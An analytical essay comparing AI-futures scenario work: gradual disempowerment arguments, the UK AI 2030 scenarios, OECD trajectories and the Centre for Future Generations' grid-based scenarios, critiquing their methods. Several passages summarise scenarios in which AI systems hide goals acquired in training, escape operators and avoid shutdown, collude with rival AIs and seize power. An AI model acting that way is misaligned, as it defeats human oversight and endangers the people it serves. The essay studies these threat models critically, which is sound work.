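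Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and the stricter ones relax their rules or lose importance. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there whoever is in front, even if one person wanders off for a while. He concludes that aligning or shutting down a single AI system or company may not be enough, and that people also need to reduce the pressure to compete.

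Retelling a story is a good way to find out which details matter, but Critch kept competition strong in every version. To show that the ending is robust, he also needed to include a version in which the large economies agree on common rules, and explain why the agreement fails.

Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument to states and culture and explained why both might stop serving people. They also dropped Christiano's condition. They think people could lose control even if every AI system follows its instructions, because the instructions would come from institutions that no longer need people.

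### Competition as the default

Storylines like *AI 2027* tend to miss this future because they need dated events and clear decisions, such as the committee's vote on Agent-4. *What failure looks like*, by Christiano, suggests that people may never agree on a particular moment when things went wrong. A bank might let AI approve loans, a ministry might let it draft a bill, and a lonely man might prefer its company to his neighbours', but none of these would make much of a turning point in a story. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent and no defining event. Carlsmith's threshold of a trillion dollars in damage would also miss it, since the economy may be booming.

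The case for gradual disempowerment as the default rests on continued competition between firms and between states. A company whose managers check every decision loses business to one whose managers don't. A country that holds AI back risks losing economic and military strength to its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues propose legal requirements for human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but they expect limits on AI's influence mostly to delay the process, because the more a rule costs, the more people gain by evading it. They write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

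Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls gradual disempowerment the "baseline scenario" even if developers align AI with its users, provided nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. Kulveit similarly says in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* that the argument matters most in worlds without an earlier, sudden loss of control. One can therefore accept the argument and still think that *AI 2027* describes the likelier danger.

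*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. This is a strong assumption, because if millions of voters had just lost their jobs, a government that still depended on them might well stop the construction of data centres.

### Would aligned AI warn people?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised the most direct objection in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He argued that if AI systems really do what people want, people can ask them where a policy will lead, and will choose another if the answer is that humans will lose all power. One of the paper's authors admitted that the paper had not directly addressed this, and that alignment with designers' intentions might be enough.

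The same author still doubted it, because good advice doesn't remove the pressure to compete. For example, ten shipping companies might each have an honest AI adviser. Every adviser warns that people will lose control of the industry if all ten companies automate their decisions, but that a company that holds back alone will go bankrupt. Each company then automates despite knowing the risk. The advisers help only if they can arrange an agreement that all ten will keep, so a lot depends on whether such agreements become easier to reach as AI improves.

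Kulveit also asks whose AI people would be consulting. Large companies and governments will probably build the most capable systems, and he expects them to serve those institutions, perhaps even against the people nominally in charge. Another participant in the discussion thought that an AI that satisfies its users' preferences will not make them wiser. An obedient AI may not tell someone that a cherished belief is wrong if they would rather not hear it.

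Greenblatt replied that some people can keep their power without anyone coordinating. Shareholders, board members and ministers all want to keep theirs, and it would be strange if none of them asked in time how to do so. This is a strong argument against the claim that everybody loses control, but it gives people outside these groups little reason to expect that they will keep any.

### Do owners and leaders keep control?

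*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* develops the same point. When human labour is worthless, income goes to the owners of capital, and the owners are people. If AI systems somehow earn wages too, governments can tax them. People with money will still decide which culture sells. The leading AI companies and the governments of the most powerful countries answer to perhaps a few dozen people, who could get truthful advice and make a deal. The essay's guess is that, if alignment is solved, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

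Kulveit replied to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that formal power can lose its practical effect. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has little say in what it collects or how the money is spent. Owners also depend on a state to enforce their rights, and they may not own the assets that become important. The English landed aristocracy started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Someone else pointed out that in 2025 most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

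Another commenter noticed a weakness in the example of the King. English kings lost their power through force or the fear of it. Charles I was executed, a revolution removed James II, and later monarchs gave way after seeing what had happened to Louis XVI. The nearest equivalent would be AI systems overthrowing some governments by force and the others then surrendering, which is much closer to the usual takeover story. Kings and aristocrats also lost out to other people who wanted their power. Kulveit's argument depends on power passing to institutions that no person controls, and his best evidence is that chief executives and prime ministers already serve their institutions more than they direct them.

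Some critics question whether the outcome would be bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be much better than leaving them to selfish and incompetent humans. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's Effective Altruism Forum announcement of *Gradual Disempowerment*, notes that few people regret the decline of the aristocracy and suggests that a peaceful loss of human power might also be good from an impartial point of view. Like the dispute over Carlsmith's sixth premise, this one is about value, and it does not affect the claim that people would lose control. A peaceful decline is also quite different from one in which people cannot afford food.

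### No dates and no thresholds

Kulveit and colleagues give no dates or probabilities, and they leave open when the loss of human influence becomes critical. But they quote a 2024 forecast by Critch, who gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that ends in extinction, and put four fifths of that chance between 2030 and 2040. His production web story cannot support such precise figures, because it doesn't specify how fast companies automate or how quickly regulators fall behind.

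A participant in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked for a simple story in which every step is plausible and AI systems end up in power, rather than a dictator or a few rich shareholders. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* attempts one. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete. Their systems don't try to seize power, but they spend most of the resources they manage on worthless aims of their own. People who use these systems still get ahead of people who refuse, and the users adopt beliefs that excuse the arrangement, such as that AI deserves to inherit the future. Those who object become a shrinking minority. The essay describes this story as coherent but unlikely. The story also requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for years, even though millions of AI researchers could be working on the problem.

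The essay argues that the slow pace is an advantage, because people could study the problem as it appears and respond better than they can today. Kulveit replies in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* that weaker AI will by then have changed the institutions that would have to respond. Judging who is right would require measuring the process, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income, its share of major corporate decisions, and the complexity of new laws. All three could rise just as fast in a world where a few thousand people own the AI systems and firmly control them. That world differs from gradual disempowerment in whether the owners could still overrule their systems, which the proposed figures do not measure.

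## The UK government's AI 2030 scenarios: five futures from a grid of uncertainties

Kulveit and colleagues followed one process and gave no dates. British civil servants have twice fixed a date, 2030, and asked how different the world could look by then. The Government Office for Science wrote *AI 2030 Scenarios* in a hurry for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 but published it only in April 2025. A new edition, *AI Scenarios 2030*, came out in June 2026. Each edition contains five scenarios. The Office chose its factors first and wrote the stories last, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* forwards from the present to see where it led.

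### From 32 combinations to five

Morphological analysis starts with a list of factors and the values each can take. With the help of over 70 experts, the Government Office for Science listed 27 uncertainties about AI and grouped them into five factors: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. It then gave each factor two extreme outcomes for 2030. For capability, these were AI that only responds when prompted and an early form of AGI that sets its own goals and improves itself. This gives 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. The Office admits that two outcomes per factor are too few to be realistic, and it restored the detail at the end by scoring the finished scenarios from 1 to 5.

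Next, the Office compared each outcome with every outcome of the other factors, looking for pairs that could not plausibly occur together. There were 40 pairs to check. Rejecting one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three factors can still vary in 2³ ways. Some combinations contain more than one rejected pair, so the removals overlap. The Office was left with 13 combinations, and rejecting as few as four pairs can be enough to reach that number. Checking pairs saves no work on a grid this small, which has more pairs than combinations, but it saves a lot on a large one. Six factors with five values each allow 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs.

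Checking factors two at a time can miss a conflict among three. Very capable AI could exist in a world of hostile states, and so could AI that anyone can download. But hostile states would have strong reasons to stop companies from giving away their most capable systems. The 2023 scenario "Unpredictable Advanced AI" still combined all three, with the highest score for capability and for access and the lowest for cooperation. In the most advanced scenario of the 2026 edition, the main developers have stopped publishing their models, partly to protect them.

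Finally, experts voted on the 13 combinations to help choose five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". They were not voting on which futures were most likely, so a scenario's inclusion shows only that experts thought it could happen. Choosing for diversity can even exclude likely futures. If four of the 13 had been small variations on the most likely course of events, a voter would have had good reason to pick only one.

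### The five worlds of 2026

For the new edition, the Government Office for Science kept the old factors with small changes, mainly separating job displacement from adoption, because firms can use AI widely without dismissing many people. The office then rewrote all five scenarios and scored each on six factors. A high score isn't always good, since a 5 for displacement means AI replaces many workers.

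| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In **Slow Burn**, AI progress slows after 2028 because computing power and specialised data run short and current methods reach their limits. AI writes nearly all code, but most organisations don't let it do much on its own. AI share prices fall sharply in 2028, which slows British growth but doesn't cause a recession. Job losses are mostly confined to junior and routine work.

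AI is no more capable in **Open Frontier**, where conflict has disrupted the supply of chips. But free, open-weight models have nearly caught up with the best closed ones, so firms can adapt them at little cost and many countries compete. Criminals benefit too, since AI can run hacking campaigns that last for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of systems, which then gather resources and avoid being shut down.

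In **Augmented Growth**, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people still supervise most tasks. Some jobs disappear and many new ones appear, so unemployment stays stable and wages rise. After several dangerous incidents, allied countries agree on safety standards, though they suspect some countries of evading them.

**Transformation Economy** has the same level of AI, but two American companies supply nearly everyone. From 2029, most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Unemployment rises to recession levels, and much of the profit goes abroad.

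In **Take-Off**, from 2029 automated AI R&D produces systems that outperform experts at nearly every cognitive task. The leading system acquired hidden goals during training and now controls critical systems. The United States and China are in an arms race. The British economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom, and unemployment is above recession levels.

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are the most useful pair to compare, because both score 3 for capability. The economy booms in Augmented Growth, where the Office thinks it could grow by up to a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9 per cent a year. Even that is modest by the standards of *AI 2027*. In Transformation Economy, lost wages reduce consumer spending so much that they cancel nearly all the growth AI was expected to bring. Equally capable AI leads to very different labour markets in the two scenarios, but comparing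 them doesn't reveal why, because the other five scores differ as well. Workers might do better in Augmented Growth because law and custom keep people in charge, because a shortage of computing power limits automation, or because more companies compete to supply AI. A minister who wanted Augmented Growth rather than Transformation Economy would still have to find out which of these matters most.

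### What changed between the editions

An annex to the new edition matches each scenario with its closest predecessor.

| 2023 set | 2026 set | Main changes in score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption from 2 to 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, with parts of Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | Safety from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |
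| None | Augmented Growth | New |

The changes to AI Disappoints and AI Disrupts the Workforce are easy to defend. The Government Office for Science renamed AI Disappoints because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. It raised the level of AI adoption in Transformation Economy because AI can't displace workers on a large scale unless many firms use it.

Merging the two most advanced scenarios had larger consequences. In the 2023 set, both had a capability score of 5, but one scored 4 for safety and the other 1. They also differed on whether a few companies controlled AI or everyone had access to it, and on whether few people used it or nearly everybody did. The Office merged them because they overlapped, and both covered the risk of misalignment. But the merger removed the only scenario in which AI is both highly capable and freely available. In the 2026 set, AI is widely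 available only when it is least capable.

The Office's own evidence gives little support for dropping that combination. The Office reasonably argues that very capable AI will probably come from large companies that control access to it. But it also reports that an open-weight model currently matches the best closed one after about three months, and that this gap has narrowed while AI was improving quickly.

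The merger made room for Augmented Growth, which the Government Office for Science added to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. In 2023 the Office had deliberately left out any largely favourable future, because most of the experts it consulted thought reaching one would require new policies. In a small study, members of the public who discussed the five scenarios found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities. That is a good reason to describe a better future in detail, but doing so makes it harder to keep government policy out of the scenarios.

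### A baseline without British policy

The Government Office for Science leaves UK government intervention out of its scenarios so that officials can test their own policies. Suppose the Treasury is considering a grant for office workers who want to retrain. In Slow Burn, few people need it. In Augmented Growth, many use it and find work supervising AI. In Transformation Economy, half the people who lose their jobs find nothing new, and tax revenue falls while more people apply. If the scenarios already included a retraining scheme, officials couldn't see what difference the new grant would make.

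In 2023 the Government Office for Science called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. The baseline also includes more policy than it seems to. Other governments act throughout. In Take-Off, for example, China nationalises its AI industry, and the leading American companies form a partnership with their government. In Augmented Growth, the countries that agree on safety standards include Britain and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. British patients also get better treatment from public services that use AI, so the government must have decided to buy it.

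These inconsistencies matter most for policies on safety and public services. If an official tested a proposal for international AI standards against Augmented Growth, the proposal would seem to add little because the scenario assumes that much of it has already happened. Yet the scenario depends on a very similar proposal having been carried out.

### Capabilities rise in every scenario

Even the lowest capability score means AI that is "substantially more capable" than the systems of 2026. At that score, AI writes nearly all code, outperforms experts in cybersecurity, and handles well-defined tasks as well as a competent human assistant. None of the five scenarios describes a 2030 in which AI is about as good as it was when the Government Office for Science published them.

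Yet the Office's first key finding is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. This is partly an assumption built into the scenarios, because no scenario built on that scale could have shown anything else. The 2023 edition was more explicit about this, listing rising capability among the "drivers of change with more certainty", which readers were to assume in the background of all five scenarios.

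The claim has support from outside the scenarios, including the growth in computing power and METR's finding that AI can complete increasingly long software tasks. The Office also has a reason from experience to set the minimum high. In 2023, its low extreme for 2030 was AI that could do little more than respond to prompts, but by 2026 AI agents were already planning and carrying out long tasks with little human help. The support for the claim comes from this evidence about the trend, and the agreement among all five scenarios adds nothing to it.

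The finding on market concentration also comes from outside the scenarios. The Office expects a few companies to go on dominating the most advanced AI, but in Open Frontier many companies and countries compete at that level. Because the Office gives no likelihoods, it can't derive an expectation from scenarios that disagree, so this one must come from its research and its experts. Its statement that adoption is rapid and extensive in "most futures" has the same problem. "Most" here counts scenarios, which experts originally chose for variety, and a different vote could have changed which outcome was in the majority.

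The Office says it didn't estimate likelihoods because that was outside the project's scope and because it holds that calculating probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty, a view *AI 2027* clearly doesn't share.

### Better AI, faster adoption

In the scenarios, more capable AI generally leads to wider use, because people trust reliable systems and can use them for more tasks. When capability scores 3 or more, adoption never scores below 4. The economic assumptions follow the same pattern. In Slow Burn, AI spreads about as fast as electricity did in the early 20th century. In Open Frontier it spreads at the pace of the internet, and in Augmented Growth at the pace of smartphones. In the other two scenarios it spreads faster than any earlier technology.

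This leaves out the future that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, in which even very capable AI takes decades to spread. On the Office's scales, that future would score 3 or more for capability and 1 or 2 for adoption. The 2023 set included a similar scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, but in the 2026 set slow adoption appears only alongside weaker AI.

The Government Office for Science lists this assumption among the scenarios' limitations. It concedes that adoption could stay low even if AI is capable, because of restricted access or persistent legal and cultural barriers, and that fewer people would then lose their jobs. It also warns that shortages of energy and computing power could hold back AI in many futures, and that public trust may be one of the most important influences on adoption. These warnings matter for planning unemployment benefits,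 because slow adoption could leave fewer people needing help by 2030 than in the Transformation Economy or Take-Off scenarios.

### Three dangers in one scenario

Take-Off is the only scenario that scores 5 for capability and the only one that scores 1 for security. It also has the lowest possible score for cooperation. If a department's plan fails in Take-Off, the cause could be AI's capability, the leading system's hidden goals, or the arms race. Slowing AI down might help with the first, but the second calls for alignment research and the third for diplomacy.

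Transformation Economy also scores 1 for cooperation but 4 for security, so on the Office's assumptions, rivalry between countries doesn't by itself make AI unsafe, at least at that level of capability. But no scenario combines a takeoff with aligned systems, as the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* does, or with cooperation between countries, so readers can't see how much either would improve the outcome.

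The Government Office for Science has reasons for combining the three. In its notes on how the factors influence each other, it argues that safety measures tend to lag behind capability and that more powerful AI intensifies arms races. But it also accepts that danger could bring countries together, as happens in Augmented Growth. A takeoff that frightened governments into cooperating would therefore be consistent with the Office's reasoning. Departments could write that scenario themselves, since the Office publishes its three levels of capability separately and encourages departments to build their own stories.

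### Sorting futures by capability alone

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes four futures that differ mainly in what AI can do. In these futures, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The paper rates AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, using a scale on which 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each. If progress continues, most scores reach 4 by 2030, and if it accelerates, AI reaches 5 on everything except handling objects and robotics.

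*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review of the evidence with over 100 contributors, uses the same range. Its four scenarios for 2030 draw on the OECD analysis, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins.

The OECD scenarios include a plateau, which the UK scenarios leave out. Hobbs and colleagues think the evidence is too weak to rule out any of their four futures, including one in which AI stays at about its 2025 level. AI has improved since then, so that exact future is no longer possible, but progress could still stall before 2030. Neither set assigns probabilities, but the OECD set, unlike the UK set, reports what its experts expected, which was AI at the level of the "slows" or "continues" scenarios.

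Even "progress continues" depends on where the trend starts. Using data up to October 2025, Hobbs and colleagues' OECD calculation projected that by mid-2030 AI would complete, half of the time, software tasks that take a person 24 days. The UK edition reports that this task length was 12 hours in February 2026. If it doubles every seven months, the rate used in the OECD calculation, it will reach about 2,000 hours, or a full working year, by mid-2030.

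A set of scenarios sorted by capability is easier to interpret, because readers can see what happens when AI improves and little else changes. It is also much less useful to a department that needs to know about jobs, prices or foreign suppliers. In the OECD paper, regulation, investment and public opinion appear mainly as factors that could speed up or slow down AI progress.

The two sets of scenarios are not independent, so their agreement shouldn't count as two confirmations. The Government Office for Science lists Hamish Hobbs among the outside experts who reviewed or advised on its 2026 edition, and that edition's descriptions of capability repeat some of the OECD paper's wording. For example, in the fastest scenario of each, robots handle "complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments".

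## The Centre for Future Generations: 512 combinations reduced to five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, built its scenarios much as the Government Office for Science did, but with nine factors instead of five. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells the five resulting stories year by year from mid-2025, each with two endings. The Centre also published four rules it used to discard combinations, so readers can count how many futures the rules removed and how many it removed by its own judgement.

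### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations ran the project from August 2024 to April 2025. It began with 25 parameters (its tables list only 22) that could change a major decision, such as where billions in AI investment go or what an international agreement contains. It then kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible and turned each into a yes-or-no question.

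| Parameter | The answer is "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI reliably completes well-defined office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI R&D | AI could make the whole research process at least three times faster |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards prevent misuse on the scale of a million deaths or a swing of over 3 per cent in an election |
| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI to its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work |
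| Narrow US lead over China | The best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all others |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with over 10²⁷ operations, about 100 times as many as GPT-4 |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched huge projects to win the AI race |
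| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, bind themselves to restrict the most powerful models |

The Centre dropped ten parameters because they were mainly causes of these nine. Several of the ten still appear as events in the scenarios. For example, good training data runs short in one, and China attacks Taiwan in another.

The Centre dropped three more, including job losses and the number of AI users, because they were mainly effects rather than causes. This excludes the slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, as the UK's 2026 set also does. In the Centre's scenarios, highly capable AI spreads slowly only when governments restrict it.

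### From 512 combinations to 210

Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The four rules printed by the Centre for Future Generations remove every world that has:

- neither automated AI R&D nor scalable alignment;
- a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, but no multilateral agreement;
- powerful open-weight models and inadequate guardrails;
- an escalating US–China rivalry without automated AI R&D.

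Grouping the parameters that appear in the same rules makes the remaining combinations easier to count. No rule involves useful agents, so both answers remain. Open-weight models and guardrails have four combinations, of which three remain. The front-runner, the US lead and the agreement have eight, of which seven remain. The last group is automated R&D, alignment and rivalry. With automated R&D, all four combinations of alignment and rivalry remain. Without it, the only one left is solved alignment with no rivalry.

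| | Before the rules | After the rules |
|---|---|---|
| With automated AI R&D | 256 | 2 × 3 × 7 × 4 = 168 |
| Without automated AI R&D | 256 | 2 × 3 × 7 × 1 = 42 |
| Total | 512 | 210 |

Worlds without automated AI R&D therefore fall from half of the combinations to a fifth. This does not make them less likely, because the number of combinations does not measure probability. If AI research turns out to be very hard to automate, there could be a 90 per cent chance that one of those 42 worlds comes about. But a team looking through the list for interesting stories will find four times as many combinations with automated research as without it.

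The Centre then used its judgement to cut the remaining 210 combinations to about ten. It grouped similar worlds, asked which groups were "must-have", and merged variations that would make little difference to a policymaker. It had expected readers to be able to handle about ten scenarios at most. Judgement reduced the list by a factor of 21, compared with about 2.4 for the rules, so most of the selection happened at the stage that is hardest to check.

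### Five scenarios, ten endings

Some of the ten stories had the same early years, so the Centre combined these and ended up with five scenarios, each with one opening and two endings. The companies in them are fictional.

| Scenario | Before the split | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Training data and investment run short, and AI agents remain unreliable | **A Bright Winter:** a last giant training run disappoints, and AI becomes a cheap everyday tool | **Decentralised Mayhem:** the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar open-weight model, and hackers exploit it |
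| Big AI | A few American companies sell capable agents that still need supervision | **The Agent Economy:** Europe builds a competitive model, and growth rises modestly | **Silicon Blackmail:** American companies suspend services in the EU in a fight over regulation |
| Diplomacy | An AI agent escapes and runs online scams, and the US and China restrict the release of stronger models | **Licensed Utopia:** researchers solve alignment, and a treaty licenses developers | **Unstable Pause:** alignment research lags, and the two powers drift back into competition |
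| Arms Race | The US and China each pull their AI companies into a state project | **Hot War:** China invades Taiwan | **Multipolar World:** China blockades Taiwan, and a nuclear standoff ends in an uneasy truce |
| Take-off | AI automates its own development and by 2030 runs whole organisations | **The Cognitive Revolution:** AI mostly serves human welfare, and people grow rich but lose influence | **Loss of Control:** the AIs had been hiding their goals, and they seize power in 2032 |

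The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sorts these scenarios by whether progress is gradual or fast, and by whether one dominant developer or many competing ones build the best systems. Progress is gradual in Plateau and Big AI, so worlds without full automation of AI research make up two fifths of the final set, double their share after the four rules were applied. Again, this share has nothing to do with how likely those worlds are. Özcan and colleagues admit that the two dimensions are not precisely defined, so the result is a rough version of the two-axis grid that the nine parameters were meant to improve on.

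The Centre wants the scenarios to show policymakers what different decisions would lead to, but several of the splits are poorly suited to that. The split in Plateau depends on whether one training run works, the one in Diplomacy largely on whether researchers find a way to detect deception, and the one in Take-off on whether the AIs were aligned all along. Policymakers can fund alignment research but can't ensure that it succeeds. Europe's response matters more in Big AI, though its success also depends on a European company training a competitive model.

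### What the four rules left out

The Centre for Future Generations judged an arms race without automated AI R&D unrealistic, because AI would probably not become a national security priority without the rapid gains from automated research. But governments can start racing because they expect those gains, before they see them. In the Centre's own Arms Race scenario, the American President launches a secret state project in 2026 after an AI finds previously unknown flaws in widely used software, but AI agents don't dramatically speed up research until late 2027.

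The story is consistent with the rule, because the race and automated research have both happened by the end, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't record which came first. But it shows that the race could start without automated research. If research had then stalled, the result would be the world the rule excludes, in which two governments have each spent enormous sums on an advantage that never arrives. That world seems worth planning for, because the rivalry might well continue after the reason for it had gone. In Plateau the arms-race talk fades once AI disappoints, and in Big AI a full race never begins.

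The alignment rule is odder. As printed, it deletes the worlds where AI does not automate research and alignment is unsolved. The Centre reasons that alignment matters less in worlds without automated research, because the systems will be less capable. That is a reason to ignore whether alignment is solved in those worlds, but not to delete any of them. The rule would remove the real world of 2025, as well as Plateau and Big AI, since nobody in either story finds a method of scalable alignment. Presumably the Centre meant to merge each pair of worlds that differ only in whether scalable alignment exists, which would still leave 210.

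The Centre also made a slip in its rule about a front-runner. It defines a narrow American lead as less than a year in its table, but as at least a year in its explanation of the rule. Under the table's definition, the rule is mostly harmless, because an American company can't be a year ahead of everybody and less than a year ahead of China. But a Chinese company could be a year ahead of everybody, which would also count as an American lead of less than a year. Without a treaty, the rule removes this world too, and none of the ten endings describes it. European officials might have wanted to see it, since they have to decide how far to depend on American suppliers.

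### Leaving out a future because it is less useful

The Centre left out the combination of powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse for a different kind of reason. It did so because it considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, "not because it is unlikely".

The pairing printed for this rule doesn't match the Centre's explanation. It removes worlds with open-weight models and *inadequate* guardrails, where large-scale misuse is most likely, when it should remove those with adequate guardrails. Either version removes one combination in four, so the total is still 210, but the choice determines whether the remaining open-weight worlds have adequate or inadequate guardrails.

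The finished stories follow the explanation. In Decentralised Mayhem, a group of researchers strips the safeguards from an open model without reducing its capabilities, and ransomware gangs use the modified model to attack shops and local governments. In Take-off, terrorists use an open model to help design a virus and release it at an airport, and the authorities contain it just in time.

This choice makes sense for an official planning cyber defences, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to ban the release of large models. Suppose open models would cause a disaster in one world out of ten and do only good in the other nine. A ban would prevent the disaster but deprive people of cheap, independent AI in the other nine worlds. An official who sees only the first world would see the ban's benefit but not its harm. The Centre was open about the choice, but a reader who skips the methodology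 could easily mistake the danger of open models for a finding.

The scenarios do include some benefits of open models, which keep prices low in A Bright Winter and give users an alternative to American companies in The Agent Economy. But AI is weak in A Bright Winter, and the open agents in The Agent Economy are slightly inferior to the best closed ones. None of the five scenarios includes a very capable open model that does no great harm.

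### Is business as usual impossible?

The Centre for Future Generations' press release for the project, *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, bases its title on the fact that every scenario examined involves significant change. That does not show that business as usual is impossible, because the Centre's selection criteria made a scenario with little change unlikely to be included. It chose parameters for their power to alter major decisions, and scenarios partly for being thought-provoking.

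The project's own list of conclusions claims more modestly that non-disruptive scenarios are "unlikely". The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* supports this with evidence from outside the scenarios. The language-learning company Duolingo requires teams to prove that AI can't do a job before hiring someone, and Hollywood writers and actors have demanded protection from synthetic scripts and digital replicas. These examples show that AI was already changing some kinds of work by 2025, but they don't rule out a fairly quiet decade. One of the Centre's own scenarios, A Bright Winter, is close to that. Most people in it have time to adapt, and by 2029 they see AI as "just another tool in society's toolkit".

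### Figures drawn from the stories

Each scenario comes with a curve for the computing power used in the largest training run and another for the automation of AI R&D. The Centre for Future Generations derived these curves from the stories rather than from a model, with some help from outside forecasts, so they are not evidence for the stories.

The computing curves start from an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 3 model. The Centre assigned each scenario an annual growth factor: 2.5 for Plateau, 3 for Big AI, 3.25 for Diplomacy and Arms Race, and 3.5 for Take-off. These factors decline over the years of each scenario, most steeply in Plateau. The Centre also adjusted the curves to fit each scenario's events. The war over Taiwan slows growth in Hot War, and growth speeds up in Loss of Control in 2031 and 2032 because the AIs are consolidating their power.

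The scenarios differ less in these growth rates than in their outcomes. Over four years, growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies computing power by 39, and growth of 3.5 times a year multiplies it by 150. Before the Centre's adjustments, the scenario that reaches superintelligence therefore has less than four times the computing power of the one in which the technology stalls. Most of the difference in outcomes must come from assumptions about what developers get out of that power, and the Centre warns that the two don't move together directly.

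The figures for the Take-off scenario don't match its narrative. In the narrative, training compute grows more than fivefold a year, and the leading models pass 10²⁹ operations by the summer of 2028. In the figures, it grows 3.5-fold a year. At that rate from the end of 2024, the largest run would reach only about 7 × 10²⁸ operations by the end of 2028, even without the slowdown. The narrative may include more of the compute used in later rounds of training.

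The Centre tracked the automation of research with RE-Bench, a METR test with seven research tasks. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 1 matches a strong reference solution. The best score in 2024 was 0.75. The Centre generally raised it in steps of 0.05 to 0.1 in the gradual scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in the fast ones, with pauses after events such as the agent's escape in the Diplomacy scenario. The steep curve for Take-off shows how fast the Centre imagined progress in that scenario, so it is not evidence that progress will be that fast.

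### How reviewers changed the arms race

The Centre sent its first drafts to outside experts in September 2024 and held structured discussions with them in November. It invited people from universities, civil society and government but nobody directly employed by the AI industry. (The methodology gives the number of experts as 20, though the printed list has 18 names.)

The reviewers' largest reported effect was on Arms Race. The Centre for Future Generations had assumed that a race between two state-backed AI projects would lead to open conflict. Reviewers suggested that the two countries might act more cautiously and settle into a long, hostile standoff. The Centre kept both possibilities, as Hot War and Multipolar World.

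None of the nine parameters covers whether a war breaks out, so the team could not have learned from the grid that the standoff was missing. Noticing the gap required people who knew something about how states behave. The grid was useful for showing which combinations existed, but the team had assumed a single ending on perhaps the most important question in the scenario, and nobody had written that down as an assumption.

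The Centre also gave Take-off a new ending after Chinese companies such as DeepSeek released competitive open-weight models. In this ending, AI development is less concentrated in a few American companies. The change came too late to be included in the structured expert discussions.

### What agreement between projects shows

Two of the reviewers were Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who were writing *AI 2027* at the time. The Centre also lists Kokotajlo's 2021 story among its models. Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who later wrote the OECD scenarios, contributed as well. The Centre's staff met other scenario writers regularly in a network founded by Convergence Analysis, which also supplied reviewers. More reviewers came from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), the Canadian institute behind *AI National Security Scenarios*.

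Some of the plots closely resemble those in *AI 2027*. In both *AI 2027* and Arms Race, Chinese spies steal an American model in 2027 with an insider's credentials or help. In both the racing ending of *AI 2027* and Loss of Control, rival AIs strike a bargain and build a joint successor. The two teams were working in the same months, so it is unclear from the similarities who influenced whom, or whether both took the ideas from earlier writing. Either way, it is hard to treat the shared plots as independent discoveries.

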